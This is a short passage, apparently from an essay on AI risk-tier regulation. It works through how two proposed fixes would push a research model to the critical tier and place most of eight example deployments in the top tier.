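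If a regulator adopted both repairs, the research model would move up twice, to critical. Seven of the eight deployments would then be in the top tier before any testing, assuming the chatbot ran on a leading model. The hospital equivalent would be sterilizing nearly every instrument. Across AI as a whole, the share in the top tier would be much lower, since these eight include many hard cases and the Council says that most AI systems pose no risk.
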